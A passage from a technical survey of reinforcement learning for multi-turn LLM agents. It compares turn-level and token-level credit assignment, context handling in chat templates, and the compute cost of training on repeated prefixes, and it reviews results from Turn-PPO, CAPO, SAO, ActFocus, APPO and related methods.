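Chat templates can also remove whole passages. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's reasoning from every turn before the latest user message. In an ordinary conversation, this saves space once the model has answered a question. But some agent programs send terminal output or error notices as user messages, so the template may remove earlier reasoning after every tool call.

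In the 20-turn coding example, suppose 400 of the 500 tokens the model writes in each turn are reasoning. If the template drops all earlier reasoning, the context at the start of turn 20 contains 30,400 tokens after the prompt, while a flat record of all the text written and read contains 38,000.

Miles includes modified templates that keep the reasoning, so the context only grows and one sequence is enough to record the interaction. However, the context is longer, and a developer who later deploys the model with the default template would give it contexts unlike those in training.

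Whenever a history has been rewritten, Hugging Face suggests another approach, which is to treat everything before the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and train only on what follows. With frequent rewrites, this may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. Hugging Face justifies excluding the earlier tokens by arguing that the training objective is undefined across a rewrite. This is true when the turns are stitched into a single sequence, but the policy gradient remains well defined when each turn keeps its own context, so the earlier turns need not be discarded.

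Discarding the shorter versions of the context may also hurt results. In *Tree Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose reasoning disappeared from the context between turns. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 28.8 when training used every version of the context and 20.9 when it used only the longest one. The gap is large, but they give few details of the comparison.

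### Collecting records from existing agents

Many agents run inside a harness, the software that manages their tools and context. Products such as Claude Code and Codex have elaborate harnesses that are hard to rebuild inside a training framework, so several systems place a proxy between the harness and the model. The proxy forwards each request and saves the exact prompt and response, which produces one record per turn.

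Claw-R1 is a data system built on this idea. Its developers, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), now call it *AgentWorld*, the name of their paper. A Gateway Server captures the calls between agent and model, and a Data Pool arranges them into turn records that developers can inspect and select for training. According to the project's page (Claw-R1, 2026), developers can connect an agent without changing its code by directing its model requests to the gateway. The system also tracks which version of the policy produced the data, so developers can leave out old records. It covers data collection and selection and leaves the choice of training algorithm open.

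A proxy can't always determine how one request relates to the next, because the harness may have rewritten the history or started a second agent. To handle this, *LEGO-RL* (2026) matches each new context to earlier ones message by message and keeps the original tokens wherever they match. It uses rewritten text only as context and excludes anything it can't align reliably.

### The cost of repeated prefixes

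Training on separate turn records takes much more compute because each context repeats most of the one before. Excluding the prompt, the coding agent's flat record has 38,500 tokens. With separate records, the trainer processes 500 tokens for turn 1, 2,500 for turn 2, and so on up to 38,500 for turn 20. The total is 390,000 tokens, about ten times as many. LMSYS also estimates a roughly tenfold difference for coding tasks of 30 to 50 turns.

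In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested joining turns with a shared history, using real coding harnesses. Over three training steps, this reduced the number of separate updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. Polar's joined sequences keep the tokens the model originally sampled, even if the server encoded them differently in later prompts, so part of this saving may come from the kind of replacement that He and colleagues criticize.

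He and colleagues set out the main ways to assemble turns for training:

| Method | Context during training | Repeated processing |
|---|---|---|
| Train on each turn separately | Exact | The whole context, every turn |
| Restore original tokens and join the turns | May differ from what the model saw | Little |
| Join turns only when all earlier tokens match | Exact | Some, after each mismatch |
| Combine turns in a tree | Exact | Little, but the training code is complex |

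Agent Lightning adds a turn to the current sequence only if the turn's context begins with exactly the tokens of the previous context and response. Otherwise, it starts a new sequence. In training runs with a coding agent, only 36 percent of attempts remained a single sequence, and the average attempt produced 2.41 sequences. This method still produces far fewer sequences than recording each turn separately, and it works with ordinary training code.

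A tree avoids more of the repetition by storing each shared beginning once and branching where two contexts diverge. An attention mask prevents the model from using text on another branch, and each token keeps the position number it would have in a separate sequence. The trainer can then process the whole tree in one pass and get the same result as from separate sequences, apart from rounding differences.

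The speedup depends on how many tokens the branches share. In coding attempts collected through Claude Code, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that between 28.0 and 88.7 percent of the tokens in the separate branches were repeats. Removing all the repeats would make processing at most 1.4 to 8.8 times as fast. On a set of real attempts where the limit was 6.5 times, their method trained a 32-billion-parameter model 6.3 times as fast.

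These figures cover only the update. *AReaL-DTA* (Zhang, 2026) reports up to 8.31 times the training throughput on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn agent tasks. The throughput of the entire process, including generation, was only 1.28 times as high with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.28 times as high with an 8-billion-parameter one. If generation takes 70 percent of the time, the share ROME's developers estimated for its cost, even an instant update would make a process that alternates between generation and updates only about 1.4 times as fast.

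### Counting each decision once

Avoiding repeated computation doesn't settle how much each token should count. *Tree Training* reproduces the average loss over $K$ branches,

$$L = \sum_t \frac{g_t}{K}\,\ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss for token $t$ and $g_t$ is the number of branches that contain it. If three branches continue from the same turn, each generated token in that turn has three times the weight of a token in only one branch. The method is faithful to its baseline, but the exact policy gradient counts each generated token once. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes a system that uses masks to count shared tokens only once.

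As with ContextPilot's snapshots, counting sequences instead of attempts can also distort the advantages. He and colleagues tested the effect of such choices by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding tasks:

| Average reward computed over | Loss averaged over | Best validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | All tokens in the batch | 35.0% |
| Attempts | All tokens in the batch | 33.1% |
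| Attempts | Tokens in each attempt, then attempts | 38.2% |

Correcting the average reward alone didn't help. The best result came from also giving every attempt equal weight in the loss. He et al. prefer this rule, although it departs from the exact gradient, because many long failed attempts in one batch can destabilize training when every token counts equally. The differences are small enough that repeated runs could change the ranking.

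## Do agents learn better when a whole turn is the action?

Three groups have tested this directly by training the same model twice on the same task, once with a separate advantage for every token and once with a single advantage for each turn. Li and colleagues did this for Turn-PPO, Wang and colleagues for CAPO, and Hou and colleagues for their token-level method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO).

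Three more comparisons appeared in September and October 2026. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared dividing the same reward among turns with dividing it among tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Turn-PPO with token-level PPO on new tasks. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that can lose their context partway through a task and keep notes in files.

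In the table, Li and colleagues' results are average rewards, Wang and colleagues' are WebShop scores out of 100, and the rest are percentages of tasks solved.

| Source | Task | Model | Turns | Tokens per turn | Critic | Runs reported | Token | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | Up to 10 | Up to 300 requested | Yes | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | Up to 10 | Up to 300 requested | Yes | 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
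| Li and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Up to 10 | Up to 300 requested | Yes | 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | Yes | 1 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Li and colleagues | Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | Yes | 1 | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| Wang and colleagues | WebShop, no discount | Qwen3-4B | About 5 | 29 to 51 | Yes | 3 | 73.74 | 74.83 |
| Wang and colleagues | WebShop, discount 0.99 | Qwen3-4B | About 5 | 29 to 56 | Yes | 3 | 71.86 | 78.12 |
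| Wang and colleagues | WebShop, discount 0.95 | Qwen3-4B | About 4 | 44 to 65 | Yes | 3 | 63.02 | 73.46 |
| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 18 to 34 on average | Up to 2,048 | No | 3 | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 to 31 on average | Up to 2,048 | No | 3 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Up to 50 | Up to 2,048 | No | 3 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
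| Chen, Yang and colleagues | Sokoban | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | – | – | Yes | 1 | 35.4 | 78.1 |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | Yes | 1 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Four long tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Up to 40 in coding | – | Yes | 1 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Hou and colleagues | AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Up to 50 | Up to 128,000 in total | Yes | 1 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| Hou and colleagues | BeyondAIME | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Up to 50 | Up to 128,000 in total | Yes | 1 | 66.8 | 62.8 |

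### Turn-PPO on shopping and puzzles

On WebShop, Turn-PPO scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than token-level PPO, a difference too small to interpret from single runs. Its lead in Sokoban was much larger, at 19 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model and 29 percent with the 7-billion-parameter model.

However, Turn-PPO not only gives each turn one advantage and clips whole turns, but also uses a discount of 0.99 and a trace parameter of 0.9. The token-level runs set both to 1, which makes the critic's later predictions cancel out of a token's advantage. Turn-PPO does use later predictions, so some of its lead may come from the discount and trace parameter.

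Chen, Yang and colleagues found an even larger gap in a visual version of Sokoban. With a sparse reward, Turn-PPO solved 78.1 percent of the puzzles and token-level PPO solved 35.4 percent. With denser rewards, the figures were 78.7 and 29.2 percent. On WebShop, however, token-level PPO did better with both model sizes they tried, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured how much results varied between repeated tests of the same trained model, but not between separate training runs. The conflicting WebShop results suggest that variation between training runs could matter.

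### The effect of the discount

Wang and colleagues kept the trace parameter at 1 and varied the discount. With no discount and a single final reward $R$, the two kinds of advantage are

$$\hat A_{n,i} = R - V(h_n, a_{n,<i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A_n = R - V(h_n).$$

They differ only in the prediction they subtract, so there is little reason to expect a large gap. The measured gap was 1.1 points, about as much as the full CAPO method varies between training runs.

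The gap grew to 6.3 points at a discount of 0.99 and 10.4 points at 0.95. But the same number has very different effects in the two versions:

| Discount | Final reward left at the first token | Final reward left at the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.95 | Less than 0.0001% | 85% |

These percentages follow from the average lengths of the attempts in the experiment. At 0.95, the token-level agent received almost no signal from the purchase for its choice of first search, so its score of 63 is unsurprising.

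It is fairer to compare the two versions at their best discounts. The token-level version scored 73.7 without a discount, and the turn-level version scored 78.1 at 0.99, a gap of 4.4 points. A mild discount per turn seems to have helped. For turns of about 50 tokens, an equally mild discount per token would be about 0.9998, but Wang and colleagues tested no values between 0.99 and 1. A token-level method could also discount only between turns, as POAD does. The experiment supports counting time in turns, but it doesn't show that all the tokens in a turn need the same advantage.

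The turn-level agents also wrote less. With no discount in either version, they averaged 140 tokens per attempt, compared with 237 for the token-level agents, while taking about the same number of turns. Discounting therefore can't explain the difference.

### One reward, divided two ways

AppWorld judges a task by running checks on the final state of its simulated apps. Ma and colleagues run the checks after every turn as well. If $\Phi_n$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $n$, the turn's reward is

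$$r_n = 0.5\,(\Phi_n - \Phi_{n-1}).$$

In an attempt with $N$ turns and a final outcome $R$ of 0 or 1, the return from turn $n$ on is

$$G_n = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_N - \Phi_{n-1}).$$

ProCredit compares this return with the average over all turns in the group. It then adds a GRPO-style comparison of whole attempts that also accounts for their final progress. A lookup that changes nothing still gets credit for the progress that follows it.

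In the token-level version, the return falls steadily over the course of a turn. Token $i$ of a turn with $L_n$ tokens receives

$$G_{n,i} = G_n - r_n\,\frac{i}{L_n}.$$

For example, a user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others. The task has three checks, each worth 0.167. The agent moves the alarm and turns off one of the others but leaves the last one on. In the turn-level version, every token of the turn that moved the alarm has a return of 0.333. In the token-level version, the return falls from almost 0.333 at the first token to 0.167 at the last.

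The turn-level version solved 8.3 percentage points more of the tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points more with the 9-billion-parameter one. With three training runs of each version, the standard errors of these gaps are about 2.1 and 3.2 points, so only the first gap is clearly larger than chance variation. At 35 billion parameters, the two versions were level. On a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete every task in a scenario, the token-level version scored 61.6 percent at that size and the turn-level version scored 59.6 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

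The formula for the token-level version is also a poor substitute for learned token values. When reasoning comes before the tool call, the tokens that moved the alarm get the least credit. The turn's tokens also receive, on average, about half of the turn's own reward. With the smallest model, this version did worse than ordinary GRPO, which ignores progress and solved 66.3 percent. The experiment is evidence against spreading a reward evenly over a turn's tokens, but it didn't test a critic that could find the important ones.

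Discounting by turn is useful only if the discount suits the length of the task. Ma and colleagues also tested a discount of 0.95 per turn, which lowered the turn-level version's success rate by 3 points with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 14 with the largest. With this discount, the first turn of a 30-turn task receives only 23 percent of the final reward, compared with 81 percent in a five-turn task. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt almost always got the most credit, so the agents learned to finish early. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter agent's average fell from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19 to 10 percent. In WebShop, which takes about five turns, the same discount lowered the turn-level score by only 1.4 points.

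### Agents that lose their context

Luo and colleagues trained one model on four kinds of tasks at once: series of related purchases, software repair, research questions and the development of machine-learning models. When the context fills up or a shopping session ends, the environment prompts the agent to write a note to a file. Once the agent has written it, the environment clears the history, and the agent must open the file to recover the note.

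Using one advantage per turn gave an average success rate of 54.4 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for token-level GAE, a difference of about 22 of the 512 test tasks. Both versions clipped each token's ratio separately, so the difference came from how they assigned credit. This experiment isolates the effect of credit assignment better than the comparison with Turn-PPO, which also changed the clipping.

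Token-level GAE did better only on developing machine-learning models. An agent on those tasks may write or revise a whole program in one turn, so there is more for token-level credit to distinguish. The result comes from 128 tasks and could also be due to chance.

### Where token-level credit did better

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, to solve math problems with a Python tool. They compared SAO's token-level advantages with two turn-level versions that gave every token in a turn the same advantage. One version used the average of the critic's predictions over the turn's tokens as the turn's value. The other used only the prediction at the last token and trained the critic only there.

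After 400 training steps, the scores were:

| Advantage | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Per turn, average prediction | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| Per turn, last prediction | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Per token | 89.8% | 66.8% |

The token-level version also earned higher rewards during training. Hou and colleagues repeated the AIME test 16 times and the BeyondAIME test four times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gap of 2.5 points amounts to less than one problem. The 4-point gap on BeyondAIME is in the same direction.

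They argue that token-level training gives the critic and the policy more detailed supervision, which helps them follow the steps in a long chain of reasoning. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it separately.

Token-level credit can work in the training of a very large agent. GLM-5.2, whose developers used SAO, has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. According to NVIDIA, the model's intended uses include complex software engineering and terminal automation. SemiAnalysis lists SAO, combined with context compaction, among the notable techniques behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But Hou and colleagues compared token-level and turn-level credit only on the 30-billion-parameter model, so GLM-5.2 doesn't show that turn-level credit would have done worse.

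### The timing of the turn's value

Turn-PPO and CAPO estimate a turn's value just before the turn begins, while both of SAO's turn-level versions estimate it at a point within the turn. Wang and colleagues point out that a prediction made after the whole turn is closer to the action value $Q$ than to the state value $V$. Subtracting that prediction removes much of the credit the turn should get.

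In the earlier example of a useless search, a revealing test and the right edit, turn-level GAE with $\lambda = 0$ gave the three turns advantages of −0.10, 0.30 and 0.30. If each turn's value instead comes from the prediction before its second token, when the model has already chosen what to do, the values are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.90, and the advantages become −0.05, 0.45 and 0.10. The edit loses most of its credit, mainly to the test before it.

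A more accurate critic doesn't solve this problem. With one undiscounted reward at the end, the exact action values satisfy

$$Q(h_n,a_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(h_{n+1},a_{n+1})\mid h_n,a_n\big].$$

If the critic predicted these values perfectly at the end of every turn, the residual from one turn to the next would average zero after any turn, good or bad. With data from the current policy, the expected policy gradient would also be zero. SAO's critic was imperfect, and both turn-level versions still improved on the starting model, which scored 80.4 percent on AIME 2025. But the experiment tested a weak form of turn-level credit, so its result isn't evidence against the design that Turn-PPO and CAPO share.

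### Long reasoning inside a turn

The tasks also differ in how much the model writes before it acts. A WebShop turn of 30 to 65 tokens has room for a brief thought and a click, so token-level credit has little to distinguish within it. A math attempt that used all 50 turns and all 128,000 tokens would average 2,560 tokens per turn. If the model makes an algebra mistake halfway through such a turn, a token-level critic can lower its value prediction at that point.

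Math problems also depend less on the environment. Before this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.0 percent on AIME 2025 without using Python. Much of SAO's improvement may therefore come from better reasoning within a single response, where the token-level MDP fits well.

Other results give this explanation only weak support. Turn-PPO's lead on WebShop was 0.03 when Qwen3-1.7B answered without long reasoning and 0.01 when it reasoned first, but both figures are too small to rely on. On Wang and colleagues' paper-search task, agents generated about 2,700 tokens over at most five turns, or more than 500 per turn, and CAPO still scored higher than token-level PPO at finding the right papers (0.318 versus 0.303). But CAPO also changes the importance ratio, so turn-level credit may not account for all of this gain. None of these experiments varied only the length of the turns.

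### Settings, critics and model size

Discount and trace settings explain much of the gap on WebShop, but they probably don't explain SAO's result. Hou and colleagues adjusted the trace parameter to the number of decisions $m$ in an attempt, setting

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,m}.$$

The number $m$ counts tokens in the token-level version and turns in the turn-level versions. The weight of the last residual falls to about 51 percent by the first decision in an attempt with 10,000 tokens, and to about 54 percent in one with 10 turns. The trace therefore didn't put either version at an obvious disadvantage.

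The quality of the critic may matter more. SAO used a carefully prepared critic, while Wang and colleagues did not warm theirs up separately before training. In their ALFWorld runs, the token-level critic's loss was highly unstable, and the turn-level critic's was steadier. Preparing the critic well could help token-level credit in particular, because that credit depends on the critic's predictions at every token.

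Chen, Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the critic's training can reverse the ranking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with the same token-level clipping throughout. In some runs the critic learned both token and turn values, and in others it learned only the kind that the policy used:

| What the critic learned | Token credit | Turn credit |
|---|---|---|
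| Both kinds of value | 67.4% | 59.8% |
| Only the kind in use | 44.8% | 68.0% |

Token credit improved by 22.6 points when the critic also learned turn values, even though the policy never used those values directly. Learning them may have given the critic a better internal representation of the task. The extra training also made turn credit worse, for reasons that are less clear. Each figure comes from a separate training run, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

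Model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. ProCredit's gap between turns and tokens disappeared as the model grew, and SAO, which favored tokens, used one of the larger models. But Turn-PPO's lead in Sokoban was larger with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion-parameter one. Ma and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by noting that larger models fail less often, so information about partial progress adds less to what the final outcome already shows. That would narrow the gap between any two ways of dividing the information, not just turns and tokens.

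### From five turns to a hundred

Most of these experiments are very different from the conditions in which long-running agents work. WebShop attempts took about five turns, and the longest average in the table is 34 turns. Earlier figures for SWE-bench ranged from 20 to more than 100 turns. The largest models in the direct comparisons use only about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.2.

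Short tasks can still reveal mistakes that would be worse in longer ones, such as discounting future rewards too heavily. The discount's effect on a distant reward is simple arithmetic and is the same for any model.

It is harder to predict how much turn-level credit would help on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues grouped ALFWorld tasks by the fewest known steps needed to complete them, from three to nine. CAPO matched or beat token-level PPO in every group, and its lead was especially clear on tasks of five steps and of seven to nine, so the lead didn't shrink as tasks grew longer within this range. However, part of the lead may come from CAPO's importance ratio, and nine steps is a short task.

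Training length also matters. ProCredit trained for 50 steps, Turn-PPO for 100 or 200, and the turn-level versions of SAO for 400. Over so few steps, a method can lead because it learns faster, even if another would eventually reach the same level. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SAO and an improved form of GRPO performed similarly at first and separated clearly only after about 400 steps, when the comparison of turns and tokens had ended.

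Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models or to shorter tasks with frequent rewards. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested CAPO on very large models. Each warning roughly describes the conditions of the other experiment, so both results could be right for the models and tasks tested.

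## Is a whole turn too coarse a unit?

Turn-level credit treats everything in a turn as one decision. But an agent may reason for thousands of tokens and then write a 20-token command, and a single advantage can't separate the contribution of the reasoning from that of the command. This should matter most when turns are long, as in the math problems on which Hou and colleagues got better results with token-level credit.

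### Sound reasoning, wrong file path

Suppose a coding agent has a 40 percent chance of fixing a bug. It reasons for 2,000 tokens and correctly concludes that the fault is in the date parser, which raises the chance to 55 percent. It then writes a short command to open the file. Four times out of five it writes the right path, and the chance rises to 58 percent. Otherwise it misspells a folder name, gets an error message and loses a turn, and the chance falls to 43 percent.

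| | Right path | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the whole turn | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Exact advantage of the reasoning | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Exact advantage of the path | 0.03 | −0.12 |

With turn-level credit, the misspelled path gets a positive advantage because it came after good reasoning, but the credit is still right on average. The correct path gets 0.15 more than the misspelled one, the same margin as with exact token values. Over many attempts, the reasoning gets an average of 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.15, which is also correct.

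Turn-level credit is noisy because the credit for the path includes 0.15 that comes from the reasoning, and this extra amount cancels out only over many samples. Exact token values would remove it, but a learned critic may add more noise than it removes.

### How much of a turn reaches the environment

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, measured how many of a model's tokens belong to the action that the environment executes. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning. The tasks were Sokoban, WebShop, a small version of Sudoku, and FrozenLake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes.

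| Environment | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| FrozenLake | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Sudoku | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 7.3% |

Nearly all the other tokens are reasoning, so reasoning dominates an update that weights every token equally. He, Zhu and colleagues argue that the useful training signal is mostly in the action tokens. Their evidence relies on a quantity called energy. If $f_{t,v}$ is the score that a frozen copy of the original model gives to vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$, before converting scores to probabilities, the energy is

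$$E_t = -\log\sum_v \exp(f_{t,v}).$$

They interpret high energy as uncertainty. For each Sokoban puzzle, they compared the average energy with how much the reward varied between attempts. The correlation was 0.54 for action tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The correlation is across puzzles, so it shows that action tokens have higher energy on puzzles with mixed results, not that those tokens caused the successes and failures. An average over hundreds of reasoning tokens could also hide a few that mattered. Energy isn't a pure measure of uncertainty, since adding the same number to every score changes the energy but not the probabilities. The published correlation comes only from Sokoban with the 3-billion-parameter model.

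Their training method, ActFocus, multiplies each token's term in the PPO or GRPO loss by a weight:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{for a reasoning token,}\\ 1 + 0.5\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{E_t-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for an action token,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the energy over the batch's action tokens. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so action tokens have weights between 1 and 1.5. If 4 percent of the tokens belong to actions and their average weight is 1.25, their share of the total weight rises from 4 to about 34 percent.

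The table gives success rates with equal weights, then with ActFocus, for the larger model in each environment:

| Environment | PPO, end of training | GRPO, end of training | GRPO, best point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 26.2% → 37.5% | 0.0% → 23.2% | 17.8% → 23.2% |
| FrozenLake | 16.6% → 27.0% | 12.5% → 6.8% | 26.2% → 19.1% |
| Sudoku | 81.2% → 95.7% | 15.8% → 79.5% | 70.9% → 80.9% |
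| WebShop | 22.7% → 36.7% | 14.1% → 51.6% | 44.9% → 51.6% |

ActFocus ended ahead in every PPO comparison, including those with the smaller models. Its very large gains with GRPO arose mainly because training with equal weights got worse late in the run. When each run is measured at its best point, the gains are 5 to 10 points, except on FrozenLake, where ActFocus did worse.

Reasoning tokens still need some weight. On WebShop, training eventually collapsed when their weight was zero, and the best value tested was 0.3. This makes sense because the agent often decides what to do while reasoning, and the command only states that decision. The exact policy gradient weights all tokens equally, so giving reasoning tokens less weight biases the gradient, which helps only if those tokens contribute mostly noise.

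The energy term is less certain to help. In the WebShop runs with PPO, the agent scored 29.7 percent without the term, 36.7 percent with it at its standard strength, 39.8 percent at twice that strength and 25.4 percent at four times. Each score comes from 256 test tasks and has a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

### Influential choices within the reasoning

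A different line of work looks for important decisions throughout the text. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) describes ARPO, which uses entropy to find them. Entropy is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many possible next tokens. It rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool result, so ARPO samples extra continuations from those points.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to both parts of this approach in *APPO*. In a set of tool-using attempts, they found the most uncertain tokens spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated at tool calls. They also sampled continuations from individual tokens and found that higher entropy did not consistently mean a less certain outcome; a model can be unsure of a word that makes no difference to the answer. The high-entropy tokens included words such as "verify" and "break", which may begin a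 new line of reasoning, but also "march" and "november".

The second finding weakens the first, because a map of high-entropy tokens can't establish where the influential choices are if entropy is a poor guide to influence. One of the paper's examples supports the claim more directly. A student council has 18 seats to divide between two grades of 520 and 650 students. The model miscalculated a common divisor and gave 6 seats to the larger grade. When it continued from a point near the end of its solution, it rechecked the divisor and correctly gave that grade 10. The attempt used no tools, so a turn-level method would have treated the error and the correction as parts of a single action.

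APPO chooses its branching points with a score that combines entropy with a second measure:

$$\Omega_i = \exp\Big(\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\log\rho_j\Big), \qquad S_i = z(\Omega_i)\,z(H_i).$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the importance ratio of a later token, $H_i$ is the entropy at token $i$, and $z$ measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the attempt's average. The discount halves a later token's influence every 32 tokens. A high $\Omega_i$ means that recent updates have made the text after token $i$ more likely. The method also clips $\Omega_i$ to keep it near 1.

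In the standard setup, the model makes four complete attempts at a task, then generates one new continuation from each of three points in every attempt, for a total of 16 attempts and continuations. The continuations help estimate advantages, but the update trains only on the four original attempts. APPO also multiplies each token's advantage by $1 + 0.5\,\Omega'_i$, where $\Omega'_i$ is nearly the same as $\Omega_i$ but includes token $i$ itself.

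With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, APPO averaged 62.2 on ten math and question-answering benchmarks. ARPO averaged 58.3, GiGPO 57.1 and GRPO 56.5. In tests on five of the benchmarks, choosing branching points by entropy alone instead of the combined score lowered the average from 58.1 to 56.3, and from 57.9 to 57.0 with a Llama model. Entropy alone is therefore somewhat worse for choosing branching points, but still useful.

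The gains are harder to attribute to finer credit. The experiments kept $\Omega'_i$ between 1 and 1.2, so the multiplier ranged only from 1.5 to 1.6, a difference of at most 7 percent between tokens. Removing the multiplier lowered the Qwen average by 3.4 points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small difference. But removing it also changes the overall size of the advantages, and the scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

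Entropy may be more useful when averaged over a turn. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, found that coding agents' low-entropy turns were more likely to contain repeated tool calls, excessive exploration or faulty commands. A model copying an earlier command can be nearly certain of every token. Their training method, HERO, penalizes the 20 percent of turns with the lowest average entropy. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO solved 40.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified using 4.5 million tokens per task, compared with 37.4 percent and 6.8 million with GRPO. But HERO also rewards attempts for using fewer tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy penalty.

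### A turn-level critic with a token-level policy

A method can estimate values for turns and still distinguish the tokens inside them. ArCHer, an early method by Zhou and colleagues, places a token-level process inside a turn-level one. It uses a store of all previous interactions to train a critic that predicts both $Q(h_n,a_n)$ and $V(h_n)$ for complete turns. The resulting turn advantage, $A(h_n,a_n)$, is the reward for the token-level policy.

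In the basic version, every token in the turn receives that same advantage. For long turns, Zhou and colleagues propose subtracting a baseline that depends on the tokens so far:

$$\hat A_{n,i} = A(h_n,a_n) - b(h_n,a_{n,<i}).$$

The baseline $b$ is trained to predict the turn's advantage from the text written so far in that turn. In the file-path example, a perfect baseline would be 0.15 once the reasoning is complete. The right path would then receive 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 and the wrong one 0.03 − 0.15 = −0.12, which are the exact token values. The first token of the reasoning would still receive the whole turn's advantage, because the turn has no earlier text from which to predict the result.

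Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for keeping the main critic at the turn level. Their worst-case bound on the error of a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large as the bound for a turn-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum length of a turn. With a discount of 0.95 and turns of up to 500 tokens, the factor is about 21. These are upper limits under particular assumptions, so the actual errors may differ much less.

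The experiments don't test this advantage separately. In a game of Twenty Questions, a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a given score with ArCHer, and more than 100,000 to reach the same score with token-level PPO. But ArCHer reuses old interactions and PPO discards them, which could explain much of the difference.

### Turn credit with token adjustments

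*VETTA*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, computes both kinds of advantage with GAE and combines them. If $\hat A_n$ is the advantage of turn $n$ and $\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{n,i}$ is the token-level advantage of its $i$-th token, that token receives

$$\hat A_{n,i} = \hat A_n + \alpha\Big(\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{n,i} - \frac{1}{L_n}\sum_{j=1}^{L_n}\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{n,j}\Big).$$

The part in parentheses is the token's residual, the amount by which its advantage differs from the turn's average. Residuals add up to zero over a turn, so the average credit is always the turn's advantage, and $\alpha$ controls how far each token's credit differs from it.

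In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. A successful attempt earned a reward of 10. The three turns had advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. In the command to pick up the book, "take" had a residual of 0.18 and "from" had −0.70. In the last command, "desklamp" had a residual of 0.42, which raised its total credit from 1.88 to 2.30.

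These numbers don't measure what each word caused. VETTA uses a token-level discount and trace parameter of 1, so every token in a turn has the same sampled return, which cancels when the method subtracts the average. With a reward only at the end of the turn, the residual becomes

$$\frac{1}{L_n}\sum_{j=1}^{L_n}V_{n,j} - V_{n,i},$$

where $V_{n,i}$ is the critic's prediction just before token $i$. The word "from" probably has a low residual because the model had already named the book by then, and the critic was more optimistic than it had been earlier in the turn.

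The file-path example shows the limit of this method. Just before the model writes the path, the critic predicts 0.55 whether the path turns out to be right or wrong. The residual at that token is almost the same in both cases, so any real difference between them has to come from the turn's advantage. The turn's average also includes predictions made after the token, so subtracting that average can introduce a bias that an ordinary baseline would not.

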